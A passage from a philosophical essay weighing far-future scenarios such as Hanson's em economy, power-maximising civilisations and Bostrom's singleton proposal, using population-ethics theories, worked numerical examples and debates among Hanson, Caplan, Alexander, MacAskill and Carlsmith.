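| Minds in machines instead of bodies | Shock may fade if their lives are good | Likely to vary | Hard to name if they are conscious | Shock may fade for those who have always lived this way |
| A society without consciousness | Shock may grow | Unknown | Nobody is there to benefit | Shock remains, since adding happy minds would be better |

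Our horror at torture does best on these checks, and our horror at artificial bodies does worst. The checks can strengthen or weaken the evidence from shock, but they can't show that a practice is acceptable when it shocks nobody. Slavery would have counted as harmless in much of the ancient world if the only test had been whether most people felt calm about it.

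## How should a very unfamiliar future be judged?

No one's moral reactions to ems or galaxies full of machines are based on experience, so philosophers also use theories that can compare any two populations. These theories can disagree sharply, even about simple cases.

World A has 10 billion people, somewhat more than are alive now, and each has a welfare of 50. World B has 10 trillion people, each with a welfare of 1. A welfare of 0 means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so life in B is barely worth living. World C has vast wealth but no consciousness, like Bostrom's uninhabited society.

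The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse (MacAskill 2025, *Better Futures*). The table uses a critical level of 2.

| World | Total | Average | Critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
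| A | 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion | 50 | 10 billion × (50 − 2) = 480 billion |
| B | 10 trillion × 1 = 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion × (1 − 2) = −10 trillion |
| C | 0 | Undefined, as nobody lives there | 0 |

On the total view, B is 20 times as good as A. On the other two views A is better, and with a critical level of 2, B is worse than the empty world. A is better at any critical level *c* above about 0.95, the value at which the two worlds are equal, found by solving 10 billion × (50 − *c*) = 10 trillion × (1 − *c*).

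The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out this consequence of the total view in the 1980s. On this view, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. B is better than A once it has more than 500 billion people. If each person in B had a welfare of only 0.01, B would need more than 50 trillion people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers consider it a strong reason to reject the total view.

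The alternatives have unwelcome consequences too. On the average view, adding a billion people with a welfare of 40 to World A would make it worse, because the average would fall from 50 to about 49, even if the newcomers loved their lives and harmed nobody. If everyone in a world had a welfare of −100, adding people in slightly milder agony would count as an improvement because it would raise the average. A critical level of 2 implies that an empty world is better than one with 10 trillion people who are, on balance, glad to be alive but whose welfare is below that level.

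A Malthusian economy isn't necessarily World B, because a subsistence income doesn't imply a welfare of 1. An em that earned just enough to pay for its hardware could be miserable or delighted. We can't use any of these formulas to judge Hanson's em economy until we know how its inhabitants would feel and what makes a life go well.

### What the totals leave out

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. In preference theories, it matters whether people get what they want. In objective-list theories, things such as knowledge, friendship and appreciating beauty also make a life better, not just because they are enjoyable.

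The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that these theories may rate many real lives very similarly. They differ sharply on odd cases, such as a person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass. An em chosen for its love of drafting contracts, and copied a million times, might be almost as odd. MacAskill imagines a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no real autonomy and never grow. If World A's people were like this, a hedonist could still give each of them 50, but an objective list theorist might give them almost nothing.

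World C's score of 0 also depends on a theory of moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that some such theories do not require consciousness. If having goals is enough, World C could contain trillions of beings whose successes and failures matter.

An objective-list score can still be added up across people, but rights are harder to add up because they concern how people treat one another. If a tenth of the people in World A belonged to the others as property but were just as happy, every score in the table would stay the same. MacAskill raises the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Rights also apply to how a world came about. If World A's founders had killed a peaceful neighbouring people for their land, its present inhabitants could have the same welfare as if nobody had died.

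Rights are much less useful for judging which populations should exist. If World B never comes about, its 10 trillion people will never exist, so nobody will have violated their rights. Anyone comparing a small happy future with a huge mediocre one therefore also needs a theory of population.

### The argument over *The Age of Em*

Hanson thinks ems would have lives worth living even though they would work long hours for subsistence wages. They wouldn't go hungry or live in dirt, and most would be copies of people who like working hard. In *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to an era when everyone happily works eighteen hours a day. But he points out that the society in *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He calls his own values "provincial and arbitrary" and asks whether he can defend them anyway because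 they are his.

Alexander also expects the em world to become worse than Hanson describes. Employers could give ems the equivalent of a powerful stimulant without its side effects. They might also control their workers' reward centres, so that an em would never want to think about anything but its task. Alexander isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

He uses the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars to show where this might lead. At first the company has an inventor who wants to improve the world, workers with families, a chief executive who wants a yacht, and a customer who drives her child to football. It then replaces its staff with robots and its inventor and chief executive with software. Later its only investors are banks that lend money to make more money, and its only customers are companies whose trucks carry raw materials to other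 factories. Each replacement raises profits, but in the end nobody benefits from the batteries.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that minds like these would probably be bad at their jobs, at least early on, though he offers no long-term assurances. Workers get more done when they take breaks, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and keep useful relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still finds time to write long essays, so he is the kind of person an em economy would want to copy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life devoted to work is worthless, but a weaker one to the worry about editing, because editors could keep the useful parts of love or daydreaming and remove the rest.

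Caplan has different objections. On Econlib (2016), he asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the present Earth, the em era, and an em era that ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson took him to be asking about the value of the whole future. Econlib published his answers the next day:

- 2 if humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally
- 5 if civilisation reaches the em era and has a decent chance of going further
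- 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year after that

Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite number of ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson answered that 0.1 points is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount. If the three points between 2 and 5 represented 10 trillion good lives, for example, 0.1 points would represent about 330 billion, about forty times the number of people now alive. But Hanson's ratings also imply that the gain from reaching the em era is thirty times the loss from human extinction.

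The disagreement between Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson over who counts as our descendants may have more to do with consciousness than with values. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan writes that he and almost everyone else would count only biological humans as their descendants, while Hanson counts ems (brain emulations). In a later reply to Hanson, Caplan concedes that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans makes sense if ems are conscious. Hanson finds it bizarre to think that a creature's moral value depends on which atoms it is made of.

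Hanson and Caplan also continued to disagree about whether threats would make ems work harder. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work, and that nobody motivates the world's few hundred most productive people that way. Caplan thinks that terror worked badly in the past partly because slave owners didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 per cent of the slaves. He expects em owners to know much better what each copy could do, so they could demand a great deal without punishing many workers. That seems plausible for accounting, but less so for research, where even the owner of a thousand copies can't know in advance which discoveries are possible.

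| Question | Hanson's view | Critic's view | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would employers edit out everything but work? | Unlikely in the early em era | Alexander: horribly likely | Facts |
| Would threats of pain make ems more productive? | Rarely | Caplan: yes, if they can't quit | Facts |
| Are ems conscious? | Treats them like people | Caplan: Hanson merely assumes it | Philosophy of mind |
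| Is a happy life of almost constant work a good one? | Yes | Alexander: it lacks too much that he values | Values |
| How bad is human extinction if ems live on? | A loss of 0.1 points out of 10 | Caplan: the worst thing ever to happen | Mostly philosophy of mind |

An Econlib reader proposed a case that removes most of the factual disputes. In this case, you wake up tomorrow to find that everyone in the world now runs on a computer, with exactly the same mind as before and a cheap robot body. Anyone who finds this terrible must either object to the change of material itself or doubt that the copies are conscious. People who don't mind the change may still fear what competition would do to the copies later.

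Most people might not use any of these standards. In the *Choices* chapter of his book, Hanson cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people evaluated possible societies in 2050. They cared most about whether future people would be honest, warm and caring, and hardly at all about population, pleasure, wealth or freedom. Hanson suspects that people talk about the distant future partly to show that they respect social norms. If he is right, it would be useful to know what people would care about after thinking harder.

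### Would reflection settle it?

According to one popular theory, what is valuable for a person depends on their idealised values, the ones they would hold after fuller reflection. On this theory, a man who drinks a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin is making a mistake by his own standards. Someone who recoils from the em world might be making a subtler mistake that a year of living there would correct.

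Carlsmith long found this theory attractive but argues that there are many ways to idealise someone's values. Suppose a novel with no factual errors turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist with full information would have read it and become an egoist too. She would then say the novel had opened her eyes, while her present self would say it had brainwashed her. The order in which someone reads books or meets people might also affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually read and meet them all.

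A person who had all the relevant information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself asking for a world of tiny flowing mirrors that compute something he can't understand. It tells him that the mirrors are "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious, and that a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith has no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

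A person could choose the method of reflection he trusts most now, but that trust might be mistaken. He could instead choose the method his ideal self would recommend, but he would need a method to find out who that ideal self is. Adding more time and more copies to check each step doesn't help, because someone could always ask for further checks.

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* also gives reasons to doubt that everyone's values would converge. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering could consistently conclude that the universe should contain no life, while someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows could consistently want to fill the universe with happy beings. More information might correct their beliefs about how much suffering there is but wouldn't necessarily change how they weigh it against joy.

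These objections weaken the theory most where different methods of reflection disagree. Carlsmith says none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to spend everything on torturing cats, so he can be fairly confident that this would be a mistake. Reflection could similarly give someone good grounds for rejecting a galaxy of tormented workers, but it might never settle whether a galaxy of contented accountants is better or worse than one of idle poets. Carlsmith thinks people in such cases partly have to create their values by choosing.

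### Should the winners' approval count?

Power maximisers would presumably approve of a world in which they had won. Hanson advises readers who dislike the em era to look at it first from the viewpoint of its typical residents, considering what they enjoy, what they are proud of and how they criticise our own time. He gives a version of this advice in *Superintelligence 18*, and tells those who still want to disown their descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

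This is sensible advice, because residents know things that outsiders don't. If an em is free to complain and says it loves its work, that is much better evidence about its life than a stranger's horror. But its approval is weaker evidence if somebody designed it to approve. MacAskill warns that future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they would be satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

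Counting their approval as votes would be even worse, because a power maximiser that could copy itself could produce a trillion supporters in a few weeks, making the case for its rule seem overwhelming. Copies of one mind also don't form their opinions independently.

If power maximisers are conscious, their pleasure and pain should count as much as anyone else's, however repellent their aims. On a preference theory of welfare, getting the galaxies they want would also be good for them, though an agent that always wants more might never be satisfied. Counting their welfare does not require sharing their opinion of the beings they displaced.

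Alexander is impatient with people who, because their ancestors were wrong about so much, approve in advance of whatever values the future may hold. He thinks they are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own. As a counterexample, he recalls a science-fiction story about a future of starships and plenty in which rape was legal and people regarded objections to it as bigotry. Readers were furious that the author had imagined such a future. But anyone who really deferred to the future's values would have to accept those too.

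### How a pleasant future could still fall short

MacAskill thinks a wonderful future may still have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best one we could realistically reach. His example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. In this world, war has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital mind suffers.

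He and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on the essay that makes this argument, use a scale on which human extinction with no worthwhile successor is 0 and the best feasible future, which only one in ten thousand possible futures would beat, is 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

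One reason for pessimism is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors instead of a sum:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Here each *x* measures how well the future does in one respect, from 0 to 1. The factors might be happiness, freedom, variety, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. A future that scores 0.9 on all five has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If its treatment of digital minds falls to 0.05, the value drops to about 0.03, although the average of the five scores is still 0.73 and the inhabitants might not notice anything wrong.

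If the five scores are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected value of their product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Only about one future in 1,300 would score above 0.5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes. On "easygoing" views, a much wider range of futures would be good enough. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

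The total view is fussy partly because of scale. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The use of resources matters too, because some ways of using matter and energy may produce far more value than others. If another kind of life produced a hundred times more value from the same resources, a civilisation that filled every galaxy with pleasant lives would still lose most of the attainable value.

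Someone could avoid this by holding that there is a limit to how good a future can be. A common-sense utopia in one solar system might then be close to that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it matters how such a view combines good and bad things.

Suppose one happy solar system is enough to reach half the maximum value, and one miserable solar system is equally bad. If good and bad things have separate limits, a civilisation that made 10²² solar systems happy and one miserable would score no more than about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which makes this view extremely fussy. If people instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the one miserable solar system hardly matters. But then adding a single happy solar system to a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million equally happy galaxies would make that future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this too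 strange to accept. Others might find it no stranger than losing half the future's value to one miserable solar system.

The product formula is also open to challenge. MacAskill compares the future to someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain, and whose wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. That seems right, but few people with chronic pain would say it had destroyed 97 per cent of their life's value. If the factors are partly added rather than multiplied, one failure removes less of the future's value than the formula implies.

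The five scores may also be correlated. A society that treats digital minds well, for example, is probably more likely to respect freedom. If the scores were always identical, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13 per cent of futures would score above 0.5. The scores are probably partly correlated, so the simple model, which treats them as independent, exaggerates how rare good futures are.

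Many people will object to the gambles that define the scale. If a common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people living happily at any time, has a value of 0.0001, then a 1 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 99 per cent chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of that utopia. MacAskill accepts that such comparisons seem bizarre, and adds that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, for example because it imposes a terrible risk on others. He sets aside moral views that don't allow such precise comparisons.

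A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers an argument that very rich people will eventually aim at the good, because they soon run out of ways to spend more on themselves and will devote the rest to their moral goals. It replies that they might spend it on endless temples to a favoured god, or might want to collect cosmic resources as other people collect stamps, which would make them power maximisers.

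On a fussy view, a common-sense utopia might be worth 0.0001 and an unconscious, power-maximising machine civilisation 0, so the difference between them is a tiny fraction of what is at stake. In absolute terms, that difference is still a hundred billion happy people at any time, just as Hanson's 0.1 points could represent hundreds of billions of lives. People who hold fussy views can easily forget this when they work only with percentages.

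### What to conclude when theories disagree

Someone who can't decide between these theories might try weighing each by how likely it seems. Suppose they are split between the total view and a critical level of 2. With equal confidence in both, World B has an expected score of

½ × 10 trillion + ½ × (−10 trillion) = 0,

while World A has 490 billion. A wins easily, but the result is fragile. B would come out ahead if their confidence in the total view rose from 50 to 53 per cent, because its population is so large that a small change in confidence moves its score a long way.

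This calculation works because both views use the same units of welfare. The average view gives World A a score of 50 instead of 500 billion, so simply adding it to the calculation would give it almost no influence. Anyone who wanted to include it would first have to decide how many points on one theory equal a point on another, and no theory can settle that by itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much this decision can matter by comparing a cautious option with an ambitious one.

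| Option | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They give equal weight to three utilitarian views. On one, value has no limits, and a common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001. The other two put a ceiling on the value of good futures, and the same utopia scores 0.8. The worst feasible future scores −10,000 on one of the views with a ceiling and −1 on the other two views.

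If all three views agree on the size of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, a common-sense utopia and the cautious option both average about 0.53. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the ambitious option averages about −333, far worse than extinction. But if the views are instead scaled so that outcomes typically vary by the same amount on each, the cautious and ambitious options are almost equal, and if the views are compared in pairs, the ambitious option is much better. So moral uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, although the choice here depends mainly on how seriously someone takes the 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

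Uncertainty gives most people a reason to worry more about suffering than their favourite theory requires. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as comparable good things. With a weight of ten, a civilisation with nine happy minds for every mind that was equally miserable would be worse than no civilisation at all.

The theories agree much more about particular features of a power-maximising future than about its overall value. Nearly all of them condemn pointless torment, because it harms the victims, violates their rights and spoils almost anything an objective list might contain. A hedonist who wants as many minds as possible and an environmentalist who wants empty planets left alone can both condemn such torment, as well as a competition that burns galaxies and leaves every side with less.

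On nearly every view, it would also be a great loss if an unconscious civilisation replaced beings with good lives. The main exceptions are views on which only suffering matters and those on which unconscious agents can have lives that go well. People agree less about whether it is wrong to own contented workers, which troubles those who believe in rights but may not trouble a hedonist. They hardly agree at all on whether a vast population of hard-working, moderately happy ems would be better than a small population with wonderful lives.

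## Should such a future be resisted, and at what cost?

A person can believe that a power-maximising future would be bad and still doubt that anyone should try to prevent it, because the attempt might fail or produce something worse. Bostrom makes a careful case for trying. If competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents by default, he thinks people could save them only by preventing ruthless competitors from arising or by changing the conditions so that ruthlessness no longer wins.

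### Why prevention is not enough

If minds ran on computers, technicians could check each new copy against the original before starting it, and error correction could make random mutations negligible. But minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and pick up ideas from others, and uploads that exchanged mental modules might combine them with effects nobody predicted. To rule out every such change, a society might have to ban self-improvement and social reform altogether. Bostrom considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

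Even a perfect ban on creating new types of beings would not prevent such a future, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Their copies would eventually dominate. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. He therefore gives only a supporting role to preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

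### Changing who wins

The remaining option is to change the rules of the competition. A government could ban outsourcing, but this would be wasteful because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. For example, an upload might gain 50 units by outsourcing its arithmetic and 5 by outsourcing decisions about its personal life. With a tax of 10 units on each, it would outsource the arithmetic but keep making its own personal decisions.

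Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate every agent that lacks consciousness or a taste for music. Many would be harmless, and some would be useful. Eudaemonic agents who own 20 per cent of an economy of 1,000 units have twice as much as they would if they owned all of an economy of 100.

Bostrom doubts that people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them without government help, partly because more productive agents could rob them, either openly or by lobbying for unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might also gradually lose their preferences or have offspring who don't share them. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. If each unit that someone contributes produces 10 units of benefit, spread over a million people, the contributor gets back only 0.00001 units. Nobody has a selfish reason to pay, although everyone would gain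 if they all did.

### Why a singleton?

A single country could adopt these taxes and subsidies, but Bostrom argues that selection would then act on countries. If one of two equal powers grew 1 per cent more slowly per generation because it protected eudaemonic life, it would have only 1 per cent of their combined population after about 460 generations. If its leaders saw this coming, they might abandon the policy long before they had to.

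A singleton would have no rivals to fall behind. Bostrom thinks it could interfere very little in most people's lives and allow experiments, because it could step in if one turned out badly. He suggests that better surveillance or lie detection could help a singleton to form, and that a series of disasters might persuade countries to unite.

Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is too strong if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. A well-defended country could keep its customs for ever while its share of the world's wealth shrank. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the country's rivals would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have used better. So the case for a singleton depends partly on whether the aim is to preserve some good lives or to fill as much of the universe as possible with them.

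### Tyranny, decay and other dangers

Caplan considers world government the great political danger. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", he writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. A ruler who never aged, or a machine that preserved a dead ruler's goals, could prevent repression from easing in this way.

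Foreign rivals also limit tyrants. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no outside world from which to learn that people could live better. They could follow the rule "Avoid all change". This is a problem for Bostrom, because whatever allowed a singleton to protect eudaemonic agents for ever could also allow a tyranny to last for ever.

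80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring. It argues that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. But anyone who founded a singleton would already have taken some of these steps. A guess published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, is a better comparison because it assumes a world government. It puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50%". Even a 5 per cent risk per century, however, would add up to about 10 per cent over two centuries and more than 99 per cent over 10,000 years, unless the risk fell with time.

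The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it. Migration protects the migrants, and everyone else can learn from it which governments are worth living under. Even a well-meaning world government would lose that information.

Hanson worries about decay as well as tyranny. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that global governance could make the whole world system more likely to rot. Assadi notes that legal systems, software and firms all seem to deteriorate with age, much as organisms do. When a firm deteriorates, a competitor can take its customers, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had previously worried about rot, civilisational suicide or a ban on colonising the universe, and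 had missed the worse danger of a competent world government with bad values.

Decay might end a tyranny, but it would also end a good singleton's protection of eudaemonic life. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily than a country could, because it would face no outside threats. He also expects such a government to overreach and promise more than it can deliver.

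Assadi instead questions whether restraint can work at all. He measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody acts, minus its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. The more strongly someone believes that competition rather than choice drives history, the less they should expect from their own choices. This is a good reason for modesty, but a weaker one if the present is unusual. People today can at least negotiate treaties across continents, which Stone Age farmers could not do.

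Restraint by our own civilisation would also not restrain aliens. A listener at Carlsmith's 2025 talk asked whether a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or end up in a wasteful arms race if it met a fully grown power maximiser, though he guesses that no aliens are within reach. Assadi notes that the problem would recur whenever civilisations from two planets met.

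Some kinds of restraint would hardly weaken our position against distant aliens. If they started a billion light-years away and both sides' probes flew at nearly the speed of light, delaying our expansion by 10,000 years would reduce our share of the sky from 50 to about 49.9995 per cent. Permanent limits on weapons or technology could be much more dangerous. But Bostrom's taxes and subsidies need not include such limits, and a singleton could defend itself with unconscious machines.

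Carlsmith nevertheless concluded in the talk that the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, at least where power maximisers are concerned. He didn't think an unrestrained future would necessarily be worthless, and suggested that people might feel about it as they do about nature, which has both good and terrible sides. On ForeCast, he said that stopping all competition might require totalitarian control at every level of society, but that limiting a few dangerous forms might be enough. Something similar already happens in present-day economies, where firms may undercut one another but may not burn down one another's factories.

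### When is restraint worth the risk?

The choice can be written as a sum. Let *p* be the probability that restraint goes well, *G* the value of the future if it does, *B* the value if people botch it, and *U* the value of an unrestrained future. Restraint is worth trying if

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *U*.

If *G* = 100, *B* = −20 and *U* = 20, this becomes 120*p* − 20 > 20, so *p* must exceed one third. In general, when *G* is greater than *B*, *p* must exceed (*U* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*). The table shows how this threshold changes with *U* for three values of *B*. The numbers are illustrative.

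| Value of an unrestrained future | *B* = −20 | *B* = −100 | *B* = −500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 33% | 60% | 87% |
| 40 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 60 | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| 80 | 83% | 90% | 97% |

Someone who expects Bostrom's uninhabited society might set *U* at 0. Someone who shares Hanson's view of ems might set it at 60 and, if botched restraint is worth −20, would need to be four times as confident as the first person that restraint would work. Tomasik's fears could justify a value below −20, in which case even botched restraint would be an improvement.

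The right-hand column describes people who fear an eternal tyranny full of suffering. They need to be at least 80 per cent confident in restraint even if they expect an unrestrained future to be mildly bad. Learning more about life in a power-maximising world would matter less to them than finding forms of restraint that do little harm when they fail.

*G* matters too. On a "fussy" view, where the best futures are vastly better than merely pleasant ones, *G* might be 10,000. With *B* = −20 and *U* = 20, a 0.4 per cent chance of success would be enough. Anyone who finds that conclusion reckless has a reason to distrust such large values, or to reject such gambles on moral grounds.

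The calculation also holds only if an attempt at restraint always has some effect. With the original values and *p* = 1/2, restraint would be worth 40, which is 20 more than leaving things alone. But if only one attempt in ten changed anything, the expected gain would fall to 2, and a campaign wouldn't be worthwhile if the losses in growth or freedom were greater than that.

### By what right?

Even if restraint is better on balance, people now may have no right to decide what their descendants will be like. In *Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith recalled that Thomas Jefferson likened keeping a civilisation tied to its barbarous past to making a man wear the coat he wore as a boy. Carlsmith thinks everyone should agree with Jefferson, and expects even good futures to be strange.

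However, unrestrained competition also limits each generation's freedom. Ems that have to give up music to earn a living haven't chosen a life without it. If later generations should be free to differ from us, we have reason to oppose rules that fix their values, but also to support rules that protect their ability to choose.

Letting descendants repeal our rules would help, but only if voting is safe from the competition that the rules restrain. A few ems that copied themselves every week could soon outvote everyone else and repeal any limit on copying. A constitution for such a society might have to give one vote to each family of copies, or make people wait a century before repealing its most important rules.

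In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, summarised in a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith traces the urge to control the future to what he calls "deep atheism". Its adherents don't trust nature, because they think no benevolent God is behind it. They don't trust intelligence either, because they think intelligent agents can keep very different values however long they reflect. They may conclude that the future will go well only if agents who share their values control it.

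Carlsmith finds much of this plausible but thinks the conclusion can lead to tyranny. If small differences in values produce vastly different ideal universes, a person might find their best friend's ideal universe as worthless as one full of paperclips. Everyone would then have a reason to want to be dictator. Carlsmith also discusses the writer C. S. Lewis, who worried about people gaining power over later generations by shaping their values.

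Carlsmith applies the norms people already use to live with those who disagree with them. A man may spend his afternoons on a dull hobby in his own backyard, and his neighbours have no right to rearrange it, but he may not torture anyone there. People may try to change one another's values by argument but not by brainwashing. These norms would clearly allow a civilisation to stop a power maximiser that invaded its neighbours or tormented captives. They are less helpful for judging one that only takes unowned galaxies, because it crosses no boundary but leaves less for everyone else.

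Patel put a harsher objection to Carlsmith, suggesting that people who want to protect a fragile "ember" of human value might be thinking in a similar way to Stalin. Stalin feared that capitalism among the kulaks, the better-off peasants, would smother the revolution, so he forced farmers into collectives, causing a famine that killed millions and almost brought down his regime. Carlsmith replied that almost everyone accepts force in self-defence, but that trying to steer where the future eventually goes is much harder to justify. He also rejected the idea of finding the right dictator, and said people should aim for a balance of power that serves many different values.

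The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a kind of loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006 after his death. He argued that people don't have to show that humans matter to the universe before giving them special concern, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge this. He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who decide that our part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be the appropriate question for a human who wanted to help them.

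On this view, people could resist a conqueror without first proving that their values are superior. But power maximisers might be our descendants rather than invaders, and they could appeal to loyalty too. Bernard Williams's argument therefore gives more support to a right of self-defence than to a right to decide what later generations will value. Carlsmith told ForeCast that he was uneasy about treating power maximisers as a civilisational enemy. He wants people to respect the human lineage but doesn't want them to lock in their present culture, or even their present biology.

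It also matters whether the power maximisers already exist. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared attempts to suppress future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. But Cronus's children were already alive, whereas a law against creating power maximisers would restrict their would-be makers without harming any existing power maximiser.

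### Narrower measures

Banning only the most dangerous types is an option between forming a world government and doing nothing, and it would leave most competition alone. Bostrom supports such bans when they are ethical, require little sacrifice and prevent a harm that is clear in advance. A ban would be easiest to agree on before any power maximisers exist to oppose it, but it would be hard to define what to ban. Another listener at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that the first power maximisers would probably be only partly devoted to power, so a strict definition would miss them.

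An imperfect ban would delay the spread of the type it targets. A type with a 1 per cent growth advantage would need about 460 generations to reach half the population if it started at one in a hundred, and about 1,390 if the ban kept it to one in a million at the start. Making the type 10,000 times rarer therefore only triples the time it needs, and ems that copied themselves weekly would complete the 1,390 generations in 27 years.

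**Protecting reserves of resources** requires less knowledge of anyone's motives. An agreement could set aside one galaxy in every thousand for eudaemonic life and let power maximisers compete for the rest. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the reserve would have 20 million. Carlsmith told Patel that resources are so abundant that many groups could get close to an amazing outcome by their own standards with a fairly small share. A reserve would suit people who want a safe home for those they love, but anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of good lives would lose 99.9 per cent of what they hoped for. It would also need guards, or neighbours who benefited from leaving it alone.

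Agreements among rivals would avoid giving one ruler all the power. Assadi suggests that pursuing them may be more promising than pursuing a world government, and cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But limiting growth itself would be much harder, because countries would have to give up far more.

On ForeCast, Carlsmith discussed a "grand bargain" in which everyone gets a share of the future that they prefer to conflict. He warned that this assumes people can make promises that last through enormous changes. If some power maximisers refused to join, the others might form a coalition to contain them, though he would rather include them wherever possible. A permanent alliance that enforced basic laws on everyone would be a kind of what Bostrom calls a singleton. It could therefore share some of a world government's dangers, but members who kept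 their own weapons and courts would find it easier to resist a tyrant.

**Delaying irreversible steps** is attractive when nobody knows how good an unrestrained future would be. Suppose *U* is equally likely to be 60 or −20, and restraint is worth 40 on average. Restraining competition now gives 40, and never restraining it gives an average of 20. If people could wait until they knew *U*, they would leave competition alone in the good case and restrain it in the bad one, for an average of

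½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50.

Waiting is worthwhile only if restraint remains possible. If the chance of losing that option while waiting is *r*, waiting is worth 50(1 − *r*) + 20*r*, which is more than 40 only when *r* is below one third. A general pause could therefore be a mistake if power maximisers kept growing during it. A pause on irreversible steps is safer. The clearest example of such a step is launching self-copying probes, because nobody can recall one already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

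Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale space colonisation until it knew how to keep its colonists loyal to its basic laws. Each generation of colonists would have to check its successors more strictly as technology improved. If the risk of disloyalty stayed at one in 1,000 per generation, a line of colonies would almost certainly break away within 10,000 generations. If the risk started at one in 1,000 and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed one in 500.

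He proposes a similar precaution for individuals, which he calls a "safety pact". Before changing its own mind, an upload could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change within a set period. The upload could then try out new abilities and values without first having to guess which ones it would regret.
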